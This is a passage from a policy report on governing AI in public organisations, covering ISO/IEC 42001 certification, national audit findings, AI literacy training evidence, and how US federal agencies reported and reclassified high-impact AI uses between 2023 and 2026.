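Yorke thinks different tasks need different pass marks, but wants organisations to justify the marks they choose. The study proposes a short assurance record with the intended use, the model version and set-up, the test cases and exclusions, the results, the rule for human review, the person responsible and the findings that would trigger action. The record would also list whatever nobody has tested, which would be valuable in our office, where a reader might otherwise assume that the October test covered interviews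 in every language.

The proposal is sensible but untried. The analysis is also limited because one person made the final judgements about the documents, and because the documents show what authorities expect, which may differ from what public bodies do.

### What an ISO certificate proves

To certify an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, an outside auditor reads its policies, interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures. The standard covers leadership, planning, resources, daily operation, evaluation and improvement, and includes a reference list of controls on subjects such as impact assessment, data and suppliers. A certificate typically lasts three years, with annual surveillance audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

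Suppose an auditor visits our office and finds a procedure that requires testing every production model twice a year. She asks for the latest test of the occupation model and gets the October report, with its 5.8% disagreement rate and a plan to retrain the model. The office has followed its procedure, so it passes. She does not recode any answers, and she has no rule under which 5.8% is too high. She might never look at the recruitment tool, either because she selected other records or because the office left the personnel department out of the certificate's scope.

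An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore shows that an organisation has an audited process for finding and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and that the standard for certification bodies makes the same distinction. The certificate also does not give a provider the legal presumption that its system meets the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the official European standards that provide it. Much of the preparation for certification would still be useful for the Act.

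Other methods examine the system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for assessing one system's fairness, reliability, security and other properties. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate, for which the tester publishes the sampling method and the maximum acceptable failure rate. Anyone with access could then repeat the test and might prove the certificate wrong, which is hard to do with a certificate for a management system. But somebody still has to decide the acceptable failure rate, and testing one version may reveal little about the next.

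A management system can help here because it should make somebody rerun the test after an update. The yearly audit also gives staff a reason to keep records easy to find. It is still unclear whether certified organisations handle AI failures better. According to *LAAF* (2026), accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and there is still little evidence about its adoption. The better evidence therefore comes from older standards in other fields. A customer who receives a certificate should ask which departments and systems it covers, and request the latest test of the system it intends to buy.

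### What twelve national audit offices found

National audit offices, which check how governments spend money and run their programmes, have begun to look for these controls. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the European organisation of these offices, combines the work of twelve offices, from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the offices worked through a shared list of 92 questions on nine topics, from national strategy to security, and Israel's office grouped the answers so that countries could be compared.

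Written principles were much more common than checks. Six of the eight countries that answered had guidelines or rules on ethical problems such as bias and privacy violations, but only two of nine required developers to test public systems for bias before deployment. Three of ten had mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for staff on AI projects. Only 44% had a mechanism for evaluating the results of AI projects, yet 78% reported that AI had raised productivity, so some governments were probably reporting gains they had no regular way to measure.

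Most questions got answers from five to eleven countries, so a single country can move a percentage by ten points or more. The questions were also about national arrangements, so a "no" doesn't mean every ministry lacks the safeguard.

Lithuania's auditors looked more closely at daily practice. They surveyed 163 public bodies and collected details from the 22 that were carrying out AI projects. Eighteen of the 22 did not identify or assess the AI risks in those projects. None carried out impact assessments or had a plan to reduce the risks. Nine had not appointed anyone responsible for the projects, and only one had a defined process for recording where its data came from. The report dates from May 2025, so some of these bodies may have improved since.

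The Lithuanian bodies said they did not use the data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 because they saw no need for them, because existing legislation already governed their data, or because the data were public and came from internal systems. The argument about legislation resembles Dumpert's view that existing rules cover most of the risks in official statistics, and it may be correct. But if a body hasn't recorded where its training data came from, neither it nor an auditor can easily check whether it followed those rules.

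Latvia's auditors received answers from 83 of the 119 state institutions they surveyed. Forty per cent of respondents had no risk management that covered AI, and the survey found no AI incidents. In the wider audit, five of the six countries that answered reported no cybersecurity incidents in government AI projects over the past year. The sixth reported a weakness in a chat tool that the developers fixed and that had never gone into production. These low numbers may mean that there were few incidents, or that few people were looking for them. An institution could test this by planting a harmless fault in one of its systems and seeing whether anyone reports it.

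## What must staff learn, and how does an organisation keep what it learns?

People report a fault only if they recognise it as one and know whom to tell. A general course on AI is the easiest way to start teaching this, since everybody can take it. In our invented statistical office, though, the clerk who checks occupation codes needs different skills from the lawyer who negotiates the chat assistant's contract, and neither will learn them from a one-hour presentation on how language models work.

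### What each role requires

| Role | Needs to be able to | A practical check |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Tell which records may go into the chat assistant, and report odd answers | Sort ten sample documents into allowed and forbidden |
| Operators, who act on AI output | Notice a wrong answer and overrule it | Find wrong codes planted in the queue |
| Owners | Explain what the AI use does and which figures depend on it, and stop it | Stop it, with no help from the programmers |
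| Testers | Draw a fair sample, choose hard cases and work out an error rate | Test a model whose errors a colleague already knows |
| Buyers | Get testing rights, data protection and notice of model changes into a contract | Find what is missing from a draft contract |
| Senior managers | Decide whether to accept a risk, and ask for the evidence first | Read a risk report that lacks a test result, and ask for it |

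Operators need to know the subject they are working on as well as how to use AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes practical skills for using generative AI at work, including writing precise prompts and checking the output before accepting it. Those skills cover much of what an employee needs to draft a letter, because she knows what the letter should say. But the clerk can check an occupation code only if he knows how the classification separates cashiers from shop sales assistants, so most of his training has to be about occupations.

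Buyers have a particularly hard job because they have to understand what an AI system will cost and arrange a fair test of it. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of how US agencies buy AI, officials at every agency covered said they struggled to understand the costs. The Army rejected one proposal for targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the licences alone. Officials on another Army project said that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure it needs afterwards. For testing, OMB's purchasing guidance tells agencies to use data that the vendor cannot access and that resemble the data in real use. Our office could test the recruitment tool on past applications that we hold back from the supplier.

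### The AI literacy duty in EU law

The EU AI Act calls the necessary knowledge "AI literacy", meaning the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, such as contractors. The duty began on 2 February 2025, and national authorities were due to start supervising it in August 2026, according to DLA Piper's *AI Literacy* (2025).

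The Commission interpreted the duty loosely from the start. According to its questions and answers, which Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, reproduces in *Article 4*, organisations do not need a certificate, a uniform course or a measurement of what employees know. An internal record of training is enough. But the Commission warned that telling staff to read a system's instructions may be "ineffective and insufficient", and that even a company whose employees use ChatGPT only to write advertisements must inform them of specific risks, such as invented facts.

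In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the duty from organisations and have the Commission and national governments encourage literacy instead. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts that Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a duty to "support" literacy, and that the final text follows Parliament's wording closely. Organisations therefore still have a duty, but a weaker one with no guaranteed result. The Commission and member states must now support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance.

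The change probably makes little difference to an organisation that already held a course and kept a list of participants, but it matters more to a regulator. Under the old wording, a regulator could ask whether the clerk knew enough. Now it can ask only whether the office took suitable measures. Other duties still concern the clerk's actual ability. According to the Commission's answers, deployers of high-risk systems must ensure that staff have enough training to operate and oversee them, which will apply to recruiters who use our office's recruitment tool.

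Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from a German regulator, adds that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if someone suffers harm. It advises organisations to first work out who uses which AI systems, for what purpose and with what risks. An organisation with a good inventory can look most of this up. The regulator recommends three stages of training, starting with a general introduction to AI, followed by training on the systems the organisation uses and then training specific to each role.

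The same guidance recommends recording each course's content, length and participants, and evaluating whether the course met its goals. The records are much easier to produce than the evaluation, so an organisation in a hurry will be tempted to skip the evaluation.

### Whether training changes behaviour

Attendance records and end-of-session quizzes don't show whether a clerk will correct a wrong code three months later. Counting how often people use AI isn't much better. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies a firm that required employees to use an AI platform and enforced this by counting their queries. To measure quality, the researchers had to sort the queries and set aside those that were repeated or unrelated to work. A relevant question would still count even if the employee believed a wrong answer to it.

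Security training offers a better test, because researchers have measured what people do after it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking on a harmful link or revealing a password. The centre randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one fake phishing email a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about that particular email. People in the fifth group who clicked saw only an error message.

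Employees who received training clicked on simulated phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't. The content of the email made a far larger difference. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a fake password notice, while 31% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. If an email fooled 31% of our office's 800 staff, 248 people would click. A 1.7-point improvement would prevent about 14 of those clicks, and an attacker may need only one. The office would gain more by limiting what an attacker can do with a stolen password.

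One reason is that few people read the pages. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking again than people in the interactive groups who had not. People who finished a static page did not do better, as they should have if the difference arose only because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that the interactive exercises taught something, but they leave open whether the exercises would work on people who had to be pushed to finish.

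The employees also had to take a security course every year. Those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it nearly a year earlier.

Training may still have value. The 1.7-point figure is an average over whole groups, including people who had never clicked and so had never seen a training page. If a third of a group had seen one, the same average would mean an effect of about five points on those people. The annual course had no untrained comparison group, so the steady click rate could mean either that the course never worked or that its effect lasts all year. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because, in earlier studies, the benefit of such courses faded within months.

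The experiment provides even less evidence about training people to check AI output. A phishing email reaches busy people who are thinking about something else, while our clerk opens his queue to look for mistakes, so training could work better or worse for him. The results also come from a single medical centre.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training employees after they clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make them more resilient, and may have made them more susceptible. But employees who reported suspicious emails helped the company detect new attacks quickly, and they kept reporting over long periods. A button for reporting odd answers from the chat assistant might therefore help our office more than a second training course, as long as somebody reads the reports.

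### Experiments with AI users

Experiments on training staff to use AI are rarer. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), one of the largest workplace experiments, covered more than 7,000 workers at 66 firms, but it randomised access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so it can't show what training adds.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Copilot. Employees in the morning session got standard instruction in Copilot's features. Those in the afternoon session learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and refining its answers over several rounds. Each employee then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company, and a language model graded the responses. The thought-partner group's best documents scored higher than the other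 group's best, but the rest of its documents did not.

The evidence for even that modest gain is weak. The two courses took place at different times of day, people in one group were less likely to hand in a document, and the grades were sensitive to length. Both groups received training, so the comparison does not show whether either course was better than none. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Most importantly here, they graded the quality of the documents and did not test whether employees could catch an error by the AI.

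In the same experiment, researchers told some pairs of employees to meet online, discuss a plan and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. These pairs produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who worked as they liked. Many could not follow the procedure. Of the 165 people the researchers could classify, 77 could not meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. Before adopting a detailed procedure for using AI, an office should watch a few people try to follow it.

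A trial with doctors in Pakistan comes closer to the clerk's problem. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, before diagnosing six invented cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

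Every doctor had the training, so the trial could not measure how much worse they would have done without it. But after 20 hours of training, far more than most offices could give a clerk, they were still vulnerable to bad advice.

Professional experience does not remove the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The later error rate of 12 in 40 was deliberately high, but the first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Our clerk also sees mostly correct suggestions, so he may come to trust them in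 the same way.

Training can improve the advice people get from an AI, but their own mistakes can still affect it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a course on AI literacy and prompting on people who had to rank items with an AI's help. After the course, the AI repeated users' wrong rankings less often, but users' errors still spread into its answers. They recommend changing the systems as well as teaching the users. Our office could do this by having the clerk choose a code before the software shows the model's suggestion. The clerk would work more slowly, so the office might do this for only a sample of answers.

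The office can also run its own experiment. If it has ten coding clerks, it could train five, chosen at random, in January and the other five in April. Between the two sessions, it would plant 40 wrong codes in each clerk's queue. If the trained clerks catch 172 of their 200 errors (86%) and the others catch 160 (80%), the estimated gain is six points. Treating every result as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 13 points, but the true interval is wider because one unusually careful clerk affects 40 results. An office this small would probably miss a modest improvement, though it could detect a large one. Several statistical offices that used the same course and the same kind of planted errors could combine their results.

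### How organisations lose what they learn

Employees also learn a lot outside formal courses. *Beyond Training* (2025) examines how US workers learn to use Copilot through trial and error, conversations with colleagues and their own exploration. *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports on 31 interviews in eight administrations, where enthusiasm for generative AI was high but most were still working out how to use it strategically and safely. The person who knows a tool best may therefore be a programmer who has used it every day for a year, and the organisation may lose that knowledge when she leaves.

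GAO found the same weakness in US government purchasing. It examined 13 AI acquisitions at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. OMB had told agencies to share what they learned, including useful contract clauses, through an online repository that GSA developed. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons to put in it.

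The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. In January 2023 it dropped the system because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. Nobody wrote down what the team had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of Homeland Security, found that a model for spotting storm and flood damage in aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of their feedback, so colleagues who used the same contract after a disaster elsewhere might not have known about these problems. The agency has since retired the tool, but the next one could easily have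 the same weaknesses.

Teams learned from their own mistakes. The Defense Department's Maven project, which uses AI to find potential targets in images, began with contracts that contained too few requirements to hold vendors to account. Its staff later wrote stricter contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. Any first-time buyer of AI could use these lessons, but officials at all the agencies GAO reviewed said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

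Officials at the four agencies said their policies did not require them to document lessons, and GAO confirmed this. This gives some support to the idea that a compliance duty can start useful work, since a general instruction to share knowledge had produced no systematic collection. But the explanation is convenient for the officials, and the Maven team improved its contracts without any such rule. GAO recommended that the four agencies make collection mandatory, and all agreed. Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they may not be typical, and it did not test whether buyers with access to written lessons make better purchases.

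A mandatory lessons document can also end up in a folder that nobody opens. Our office will do better if it puts each lesson where the next person has to see it. Suppose the clerks notice that the occupation model confuses delivery riders with postal workers. Adding 50 such answers to the test that every new version must pass would be more useful than writing a memo, because the test will catch the problem even after the clerks have left. A lesson about a contract belongs in the template for the next contract. The inventory could require a reason before anyone can close a retired tool's entry.

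Staff lose some skills unless they practise them. Once a year, while the owner of the occupation model is on holiday, the deputy owner should stop the model and arrange for clerks to code occupations by hand. Staff should also record a date and version number with each lesson about a supplier's model, because the supplier may fix the old fault and introduce another.

### Sharing skills between EU institutions

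Small organisations may never have enough AI specialists of their own. In 2025 the EDPS set up a network of AI Act correspondents, which, according to Wiewiórowski, lets the EU's institutions combine their expertise and pass on good practice. A small agency with no specialist could, for example, ask a larger one how it tested a recruitment tool.

The best-documented result is the mapping of AI systems that the correspondents helped to complete. The EDPS learned from it where to concentrate its supervision and what technical skills it needed to develop. This helps the supervisor, but it does not show that the institutions became better at testing or stopping a system. The EDPS could find that out by asking whether institutions had reused one another's tests or contract clauses, or by putting the same practical request to several of them each year.

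The EDPS has also started a pilot AI sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, an organisation develops or tests an AI system for a limited time with guidance from the authority that supervises it. The organisation can find legal or technical problems before people depend on the system, and the authority sees how the rules work on a real case. The AI Act makes sandboxes optional for EU institutions, but Wiewiórowski reported strong interest among them.

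The pilot also tests the EDPS, which had to staff its AI unit partly by moving officers from other work. In March 2026 Wiewiórowski did not yet know whether the EDPS had the technical skills and people to run a full sandbox, but he expected to find out within months. If it does not, institutions will still need their own specialists to do the testing, and the correspondents' network can help only when its members have time.

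## What did the US federal programme change between 2023 and 2026?

The US federal programme is the best available test of whether compulsory AI governance changes what organisations do. Federal agencies have had to inventory their AI systems since an executive order of December 2020, which Congress later backed with a law, and the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025 are public. The EU's institutions have only just started to inventory theirs. US agencies also had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards on their high-impact AI uses or stop using them.

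OMB issued one memorandum under President Biden in March 2024 and replaced it with another under President Trump in April 2025. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two and finds most of OMB's minimum practices for risky systems in both. The later memorandum dropped the duties to give the public notice in plain language and to let people opt out in favour of a human, and it added an exemption for small pilots. Agencies thus had two years to prepare for much the same safeguards, but some differences between the 2024 and 2025 inventories may come from the new rules rather than from anything an agency did.

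### How much of the growth was new AI

The combined inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports the 2025 increase as nearly 70%, which matches OMB's published files. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports 105% because it uses an older 2024 count of 1,757.

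Some of this growth comes from better counting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed in any major way. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it used to leave out. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%. Finding out whether agencies govern their AI any better requires following individual uses from one year to the next.

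### Following the same uses from year to year

Das, Vashistha and colleagues did this in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (November 2026). A palimpsest is a manuscript scraped clean and written over, and each release of the inventory similarly replaces the last. The work was harder than it should have been, because the public file for 2024 has no identification numbers and 704 entries in the 2025 file lack them. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the fields agencies submit include an identifier, but agencies may delete that column before publication, so OMB may be able to trace uses that outsiders cannot.

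The researchers matched entries only within the same agency. They first paired entries with the same or nearly the same title. A program then scored every possible pair of the remaining entries for similarity, with the title counting for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the office for 8%. It proposed the best set of pairs, and Das checked the promising ones by hand. He accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" as an earlier name for "Taxpayer 90", but rejected a match between Homeland Security's climate change assessment tool and its asset assessment tool.

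This produced 1,332 matched pairs for 2024 and 2025, 1,162 from titles and 170 from the manual check. About 800 entries from 2024 have no match. Agencies may have dropped, renamed, merged or stopped reporting those uses, and Das and colleagues do not assume any one explanation. Their results on individual uses therefore cover 62% of the 2024 inventory, and results for the rest could be quite different.

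### How agencies reclassified their riskiest uses

In 2024, agencies recorded whether each AI use affected people's rights, their safety, both or neither. In 2025, they had to decide whether each use was high-impact. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, and if an agency rejects that presumption, the use goes in a separate category. The table shows what happened to the matched uses.

| Class in 2024 | Matched uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, then ruled out | Not high-impact | No answer |
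|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects rights or safety | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Affects neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or other | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Most of the 272 uses in the top row kept the heavier duties, but 44 (16%) lost them. Agencies raised only 13 of the 1,045 uses in the middle row (about 1%) to high-impact.

The wording of the two tests probably explains little of this, since both depend on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a serious decision. A lower classification can still be correct if the agency was too cautious in 2024 or if its staff now read every case themselves. But OMB did not require a reason when an agency moved a use straight to "not high-impact", and agencies gave none for 18 of those 28 uses.

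Agencies had to give a reason when they ruled out a presumption. Of the 110 such entries in the whole 2025 inventory, 109 give a written reason, but they use only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, and that sentence only repeats OMB's definition. One entry was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching records about people. The department described the tool's output identically in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it left the question about an impact assessment blank, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer because of the new class.

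Two parts of the Justice Department also disagreed about PATTERN, which scores a person's risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Agencies put 44 uses in the extra category that they had classed in 2024 as affecting neither rights nor safety. The one benefit was that they now had to give a reason for treating those uses as low-risk, which an auditor can challenge even if the wording is copied.

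### Questions that OMB dropped

The public inventory file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Shorter forms can work better, and some answers improved in 2025. Agencies left out who built the system in about a fifth of the entries that required it in 2024, and in under 3% in 2025. Agencies now choose the type of AI from a list, so nearly all entries include one.

Other changes removed information that a safety team would want. In 2024, OMB asked whether documentation of a system, such as its performance and intended use, was available for review. Agencies reported complete documentation for 17.2% of entries, limited documentation for 31.9% and none for 16.3%. OMB also asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and more than 60% of the answers were "no". OMB had dropped both questions by 2025. The documentation question was worth repeating because the results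 were poor, and without it the public can't find out whether they have improved.

OMB added a question about whether operators had sufficient training, but only for deployed high-impact uses. Agencies reported established training for 18.1% of these uses. The Justice Department described training as in progress in every entry, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left every answer blank.

Changes in the answers often depended on who filled in the form. Das and colleagues compared four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. The Interior Department went from mostly reporting that its AI had a security approval to mostly reporting that it did not, possibly because somebody read the question differently.

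The study's evidence is weakest on safeguards. Agencies had to report on impact assessments in both years for only 26 matched uses. They answered both times for 17 of these and left the other nine blank in 2025, so the data don't show whether assessments have become more common.

### Commercial AI

OMB also changed how agencies report ordinary commercial products. In 2024, each entry recorded whether the use was one of 19 common tasks, such as searching for information. In 2025, each agency could instead complete a single checklist of 20 tasks. OMB argued that reporting every instance individually was "impracticable" as AI spreads through office software. High-impact uses of commercial products still need their own entries.

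The argument is reasonable, since 800 records of people drafting emails would be of little use. But the change makes figures from before and after it hard to compare. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7%, and some of that rise is probably due to agencies ticking one box instead of filing individual entries. Thirty-seven of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but they did not have to report what data it handled or who oversaw it.

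The list includes "Generating code using AI" and writing first drafts of documents. If our invented statistical office belonged to the US government, it could probably report its coding agent and chat assistant, its two riskiest systems, by ticking two boxes. The guidance doesn't prevent it from keeping full entries for them in its own inventory, but if it collected only what OMB requests, it would know much less about the agent than about the occupation model.

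One change in 2025 did make the inventory more useful in an emergency. Agencies now give the vendor's name instead of a contract number. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon. To comply, an agency had to find every use of one company's models, a task similar to the first request in our tests of capability. Anthropic's Claude appears 25 times in the inventory, mostly in entries from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Agencies can start such a search quickly with the vendor field, but they may miss Claude where it is part of another company's product.

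### The April 2026 deadline

Shortly after the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their replies with their inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Labor Department said it met every requirement and had paused or discontinued any AI use that fell short. It did not say how many uses it had stopped. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

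NASA said it had removed noncompliant uses and that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails. But according to its inventory, it was still developing the monitoring for that use and had not completed the independent review. The State Department had retired one high-impact use, and its other two had no information about an appeal process. The Environmental Protection Agency moved a records management system out of the high-impact class and had not finished the safeguards for the only deployed system still in that class.

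The Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, two versions of Microsoft Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as "not high-impact", so they no longer needed the safeguards. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not reply.

An agency that can't follow one of the practices may also waive it. Langevin considers the 2025 test for waivers more permissive than the old one. But the 2024 memorandum already allowed a waiver if a practice would be an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). Of the 20 agency plans that FedScoop found in autumn 2025, 17 addressed waivers and none reported granting one.

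By April 2026, the Energy Department had one of the few visible waivers. It exempts a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which finds lessons learned in old documents, from the requirement for an independent review. The department classes the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need the waiver.

Waivers are probably rare because an agency has easier ways to avoid the practices.

| Way to avoid the practices | What the agency must do | Example |
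|---|---|---|
| Retire the system | Stop using it and list it once as retired | A State Department pilot |
| Return it to development | Take it out of operation | Some of four systems at Veterans Affairs |
| Make it a pilot | Keep it small and temporary, with approval from the Chief AI Officer | A licence-plate tool at Homeland Security |
| Waive a practice | Assess the risk in writing, tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary | The document tool at Los Alamos |
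| Rule out the presumption | Record a reason | A visa database at Homeland Security |
| Class it as not high-impact | Change the answer, with no public reason required | Copilot at Oak Ridge |

Retiring a system or taking it out of operation removes the danger, at least until the system is used again. The other four options let staff keep using it as before. A waiver is the most honest of these four because the agency admits that a safeguard is missing, but it also takes the most work and attracts the most attention. OMB could correct this imbalance by requiring agencies to publish their reason, with evidence, whenever they lower a system's class.

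### The blank answers from Veterans Affairs

Veterans Affairs has nearly half of the government's 445 high-impact uses, so its answers strongly affect any overall figure. Das and colleagues found 94 deployed high-impact uses at the department with no answer about potential impacts, but FedScoop reported in April that the department had filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses.

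Both accounts are correct, because they describe different files. Das and colleagues used OMB's combined inventory, based on agencies' earlier submissions. Veterans Affairs then posted a fuller version on its own website. Of the 94 uses, the department completed the fields for 90 and either retired the other four or returned them to development.

The update matters most for the finding on training. The 18.1% in OMB's file corresponds to 41 of 227 deployed high-impact uses. Leaving out the 94 blank entries from Veterans Affairs raises the share to 41 of 133, or 31%. If the department reported established training for all 90 of its remaining uses, the government-wide share would be 131 of 223, or 59%. If it reported none, the share would still be about 18%. The published figure therefore reflects missing answers more than how many operators are competent.

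The completed fields are not strong evidence either, because most are multiple-choice questions. Veterans Affairs answered about 800 of these questions between the two versions, and a reader can't tell whether it was recording work it had already done, rushing to finish it or just picking the right options.

OMB's 2025 file also lacked useful details that had been reported a year earlier. In 2024, Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including laboratory results, medications and social history, and disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025, these entries were all blank, with no sign that the model had changed.

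### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact uses, among them an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. In March 2026, Langevin named it among the agencies with the most developed AI governance, with central oversight, detailed inventories and its own review process. It still missed the April deadline and posted its update in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). A long partial government shutdown may explain some of the delay. But OMB had told agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use that lacked the safeguards, and the update does not show whether the department did that between April and July.

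In the new version, the department filled in most of the missing safeguard fields. It also reclassified Answer Engine, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, as high-impact and described its safeguards. The department gave no reason for the change and marked the appeal process as not applicable, although an outside lawyer told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

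Other entries lost information. Customs and Border Protection had described the safeguards for an identity tool that travellers use on their phones. When it decided that the tool was not high-impact, it deleted those answers and gave no justification. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been in operation since September 2025, and removed every safeguard field. Those fields had all read "in-progress", so little detail was lost, but the public can no longer check whether anyone finished the work.

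The update also showed that the public inventory could lag behind actual use by about a year. ICE now gave June 2025 as the starting date for a high-impact translation tool that it uses in immigration interviews. The January version had described the tool as not yet deployed.

The department retired four systems, including ICE's Hurricane Score. Since 2019, this tool had scored people with open immigration cases from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. In its 2024 inventory, the department named false positives and bias as risks and reported a process for contesting the result. In the 2025 inventory, it named only false positives and said the law ruled out an appeal.

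ICE also retired a tool for screening job applications that it had deployed in January 2026. According to the tool's entry, the impact assessment would identify potential impacts. ICE may have dropped the tool because the assessment found a serious problem, which is how the programme is supposed to work. ICE may equally have found the tool useless or too expensive.

### Whether agencies made their systems safer

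The best evidence for the programme is that agencies stopped using some systems. Apart from the cases around the deadline, agencies had retired 80 of the 584 matched uses that were in operation in 2024, and 128 of the 543 then in development. MeriTalk reports that Veterans Affairs alone listed 72 retired uses in 2025. But organisations often abandon software for other reasons, and the inventories have no field for why a use was retired.

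Comparing the retirement rates of high-impact and other uses could separate the effect of the deadline from ordinary turnover. Only high-impact uses had to comply, so if the deadline caused retirements, agencies should have retired them at a higher rate than other uses in the months around April 2026. Three of the four systems retired at Homeland Security were high-impact, which fits this explanation, but four cases are far too few to establish it. OMB could make the comparison for the whole government from files it already has.

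The evidence that agencies avoided their duties is also incomplete. Some of the moves to a lower class look reasonable, since a records management system may never have belonged among the riskiest uses. Others look much worse, especially where an agency kept the same description and deleted the safeguards. Among the uses that Das and colleagues could match, 84% of those affecting rights or safety stayed in the top class, so most agencies did not avoid the rules by relabelling uses. That figure does not show whether the safeguards work, and it excludes the April and July changes, which came too late.

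An inspector could learn more from examining the 44 reclassified uses than from counting the whole inventory again. For each one, the agency should be able to show what changed, such as a new instruction that staff must decide before they see the AI's output. If the agency can show only a new label, the old safeguards should still apply.

### What inspectors found inside agencies

Public files omit much of what agencies know. The Labor Department keeps its impact assessment forms in an internal repository, and the Transportation Department tracks waivers and risk-reduction plans in an internal system. Agencies may also withhold whole entries when the law allows it, as GAO found at the IRS. An agency with a thin public entry may therefore have done careful work, but inspectors with access to staff and internal documents have also found problems that outsiders could not have seen.

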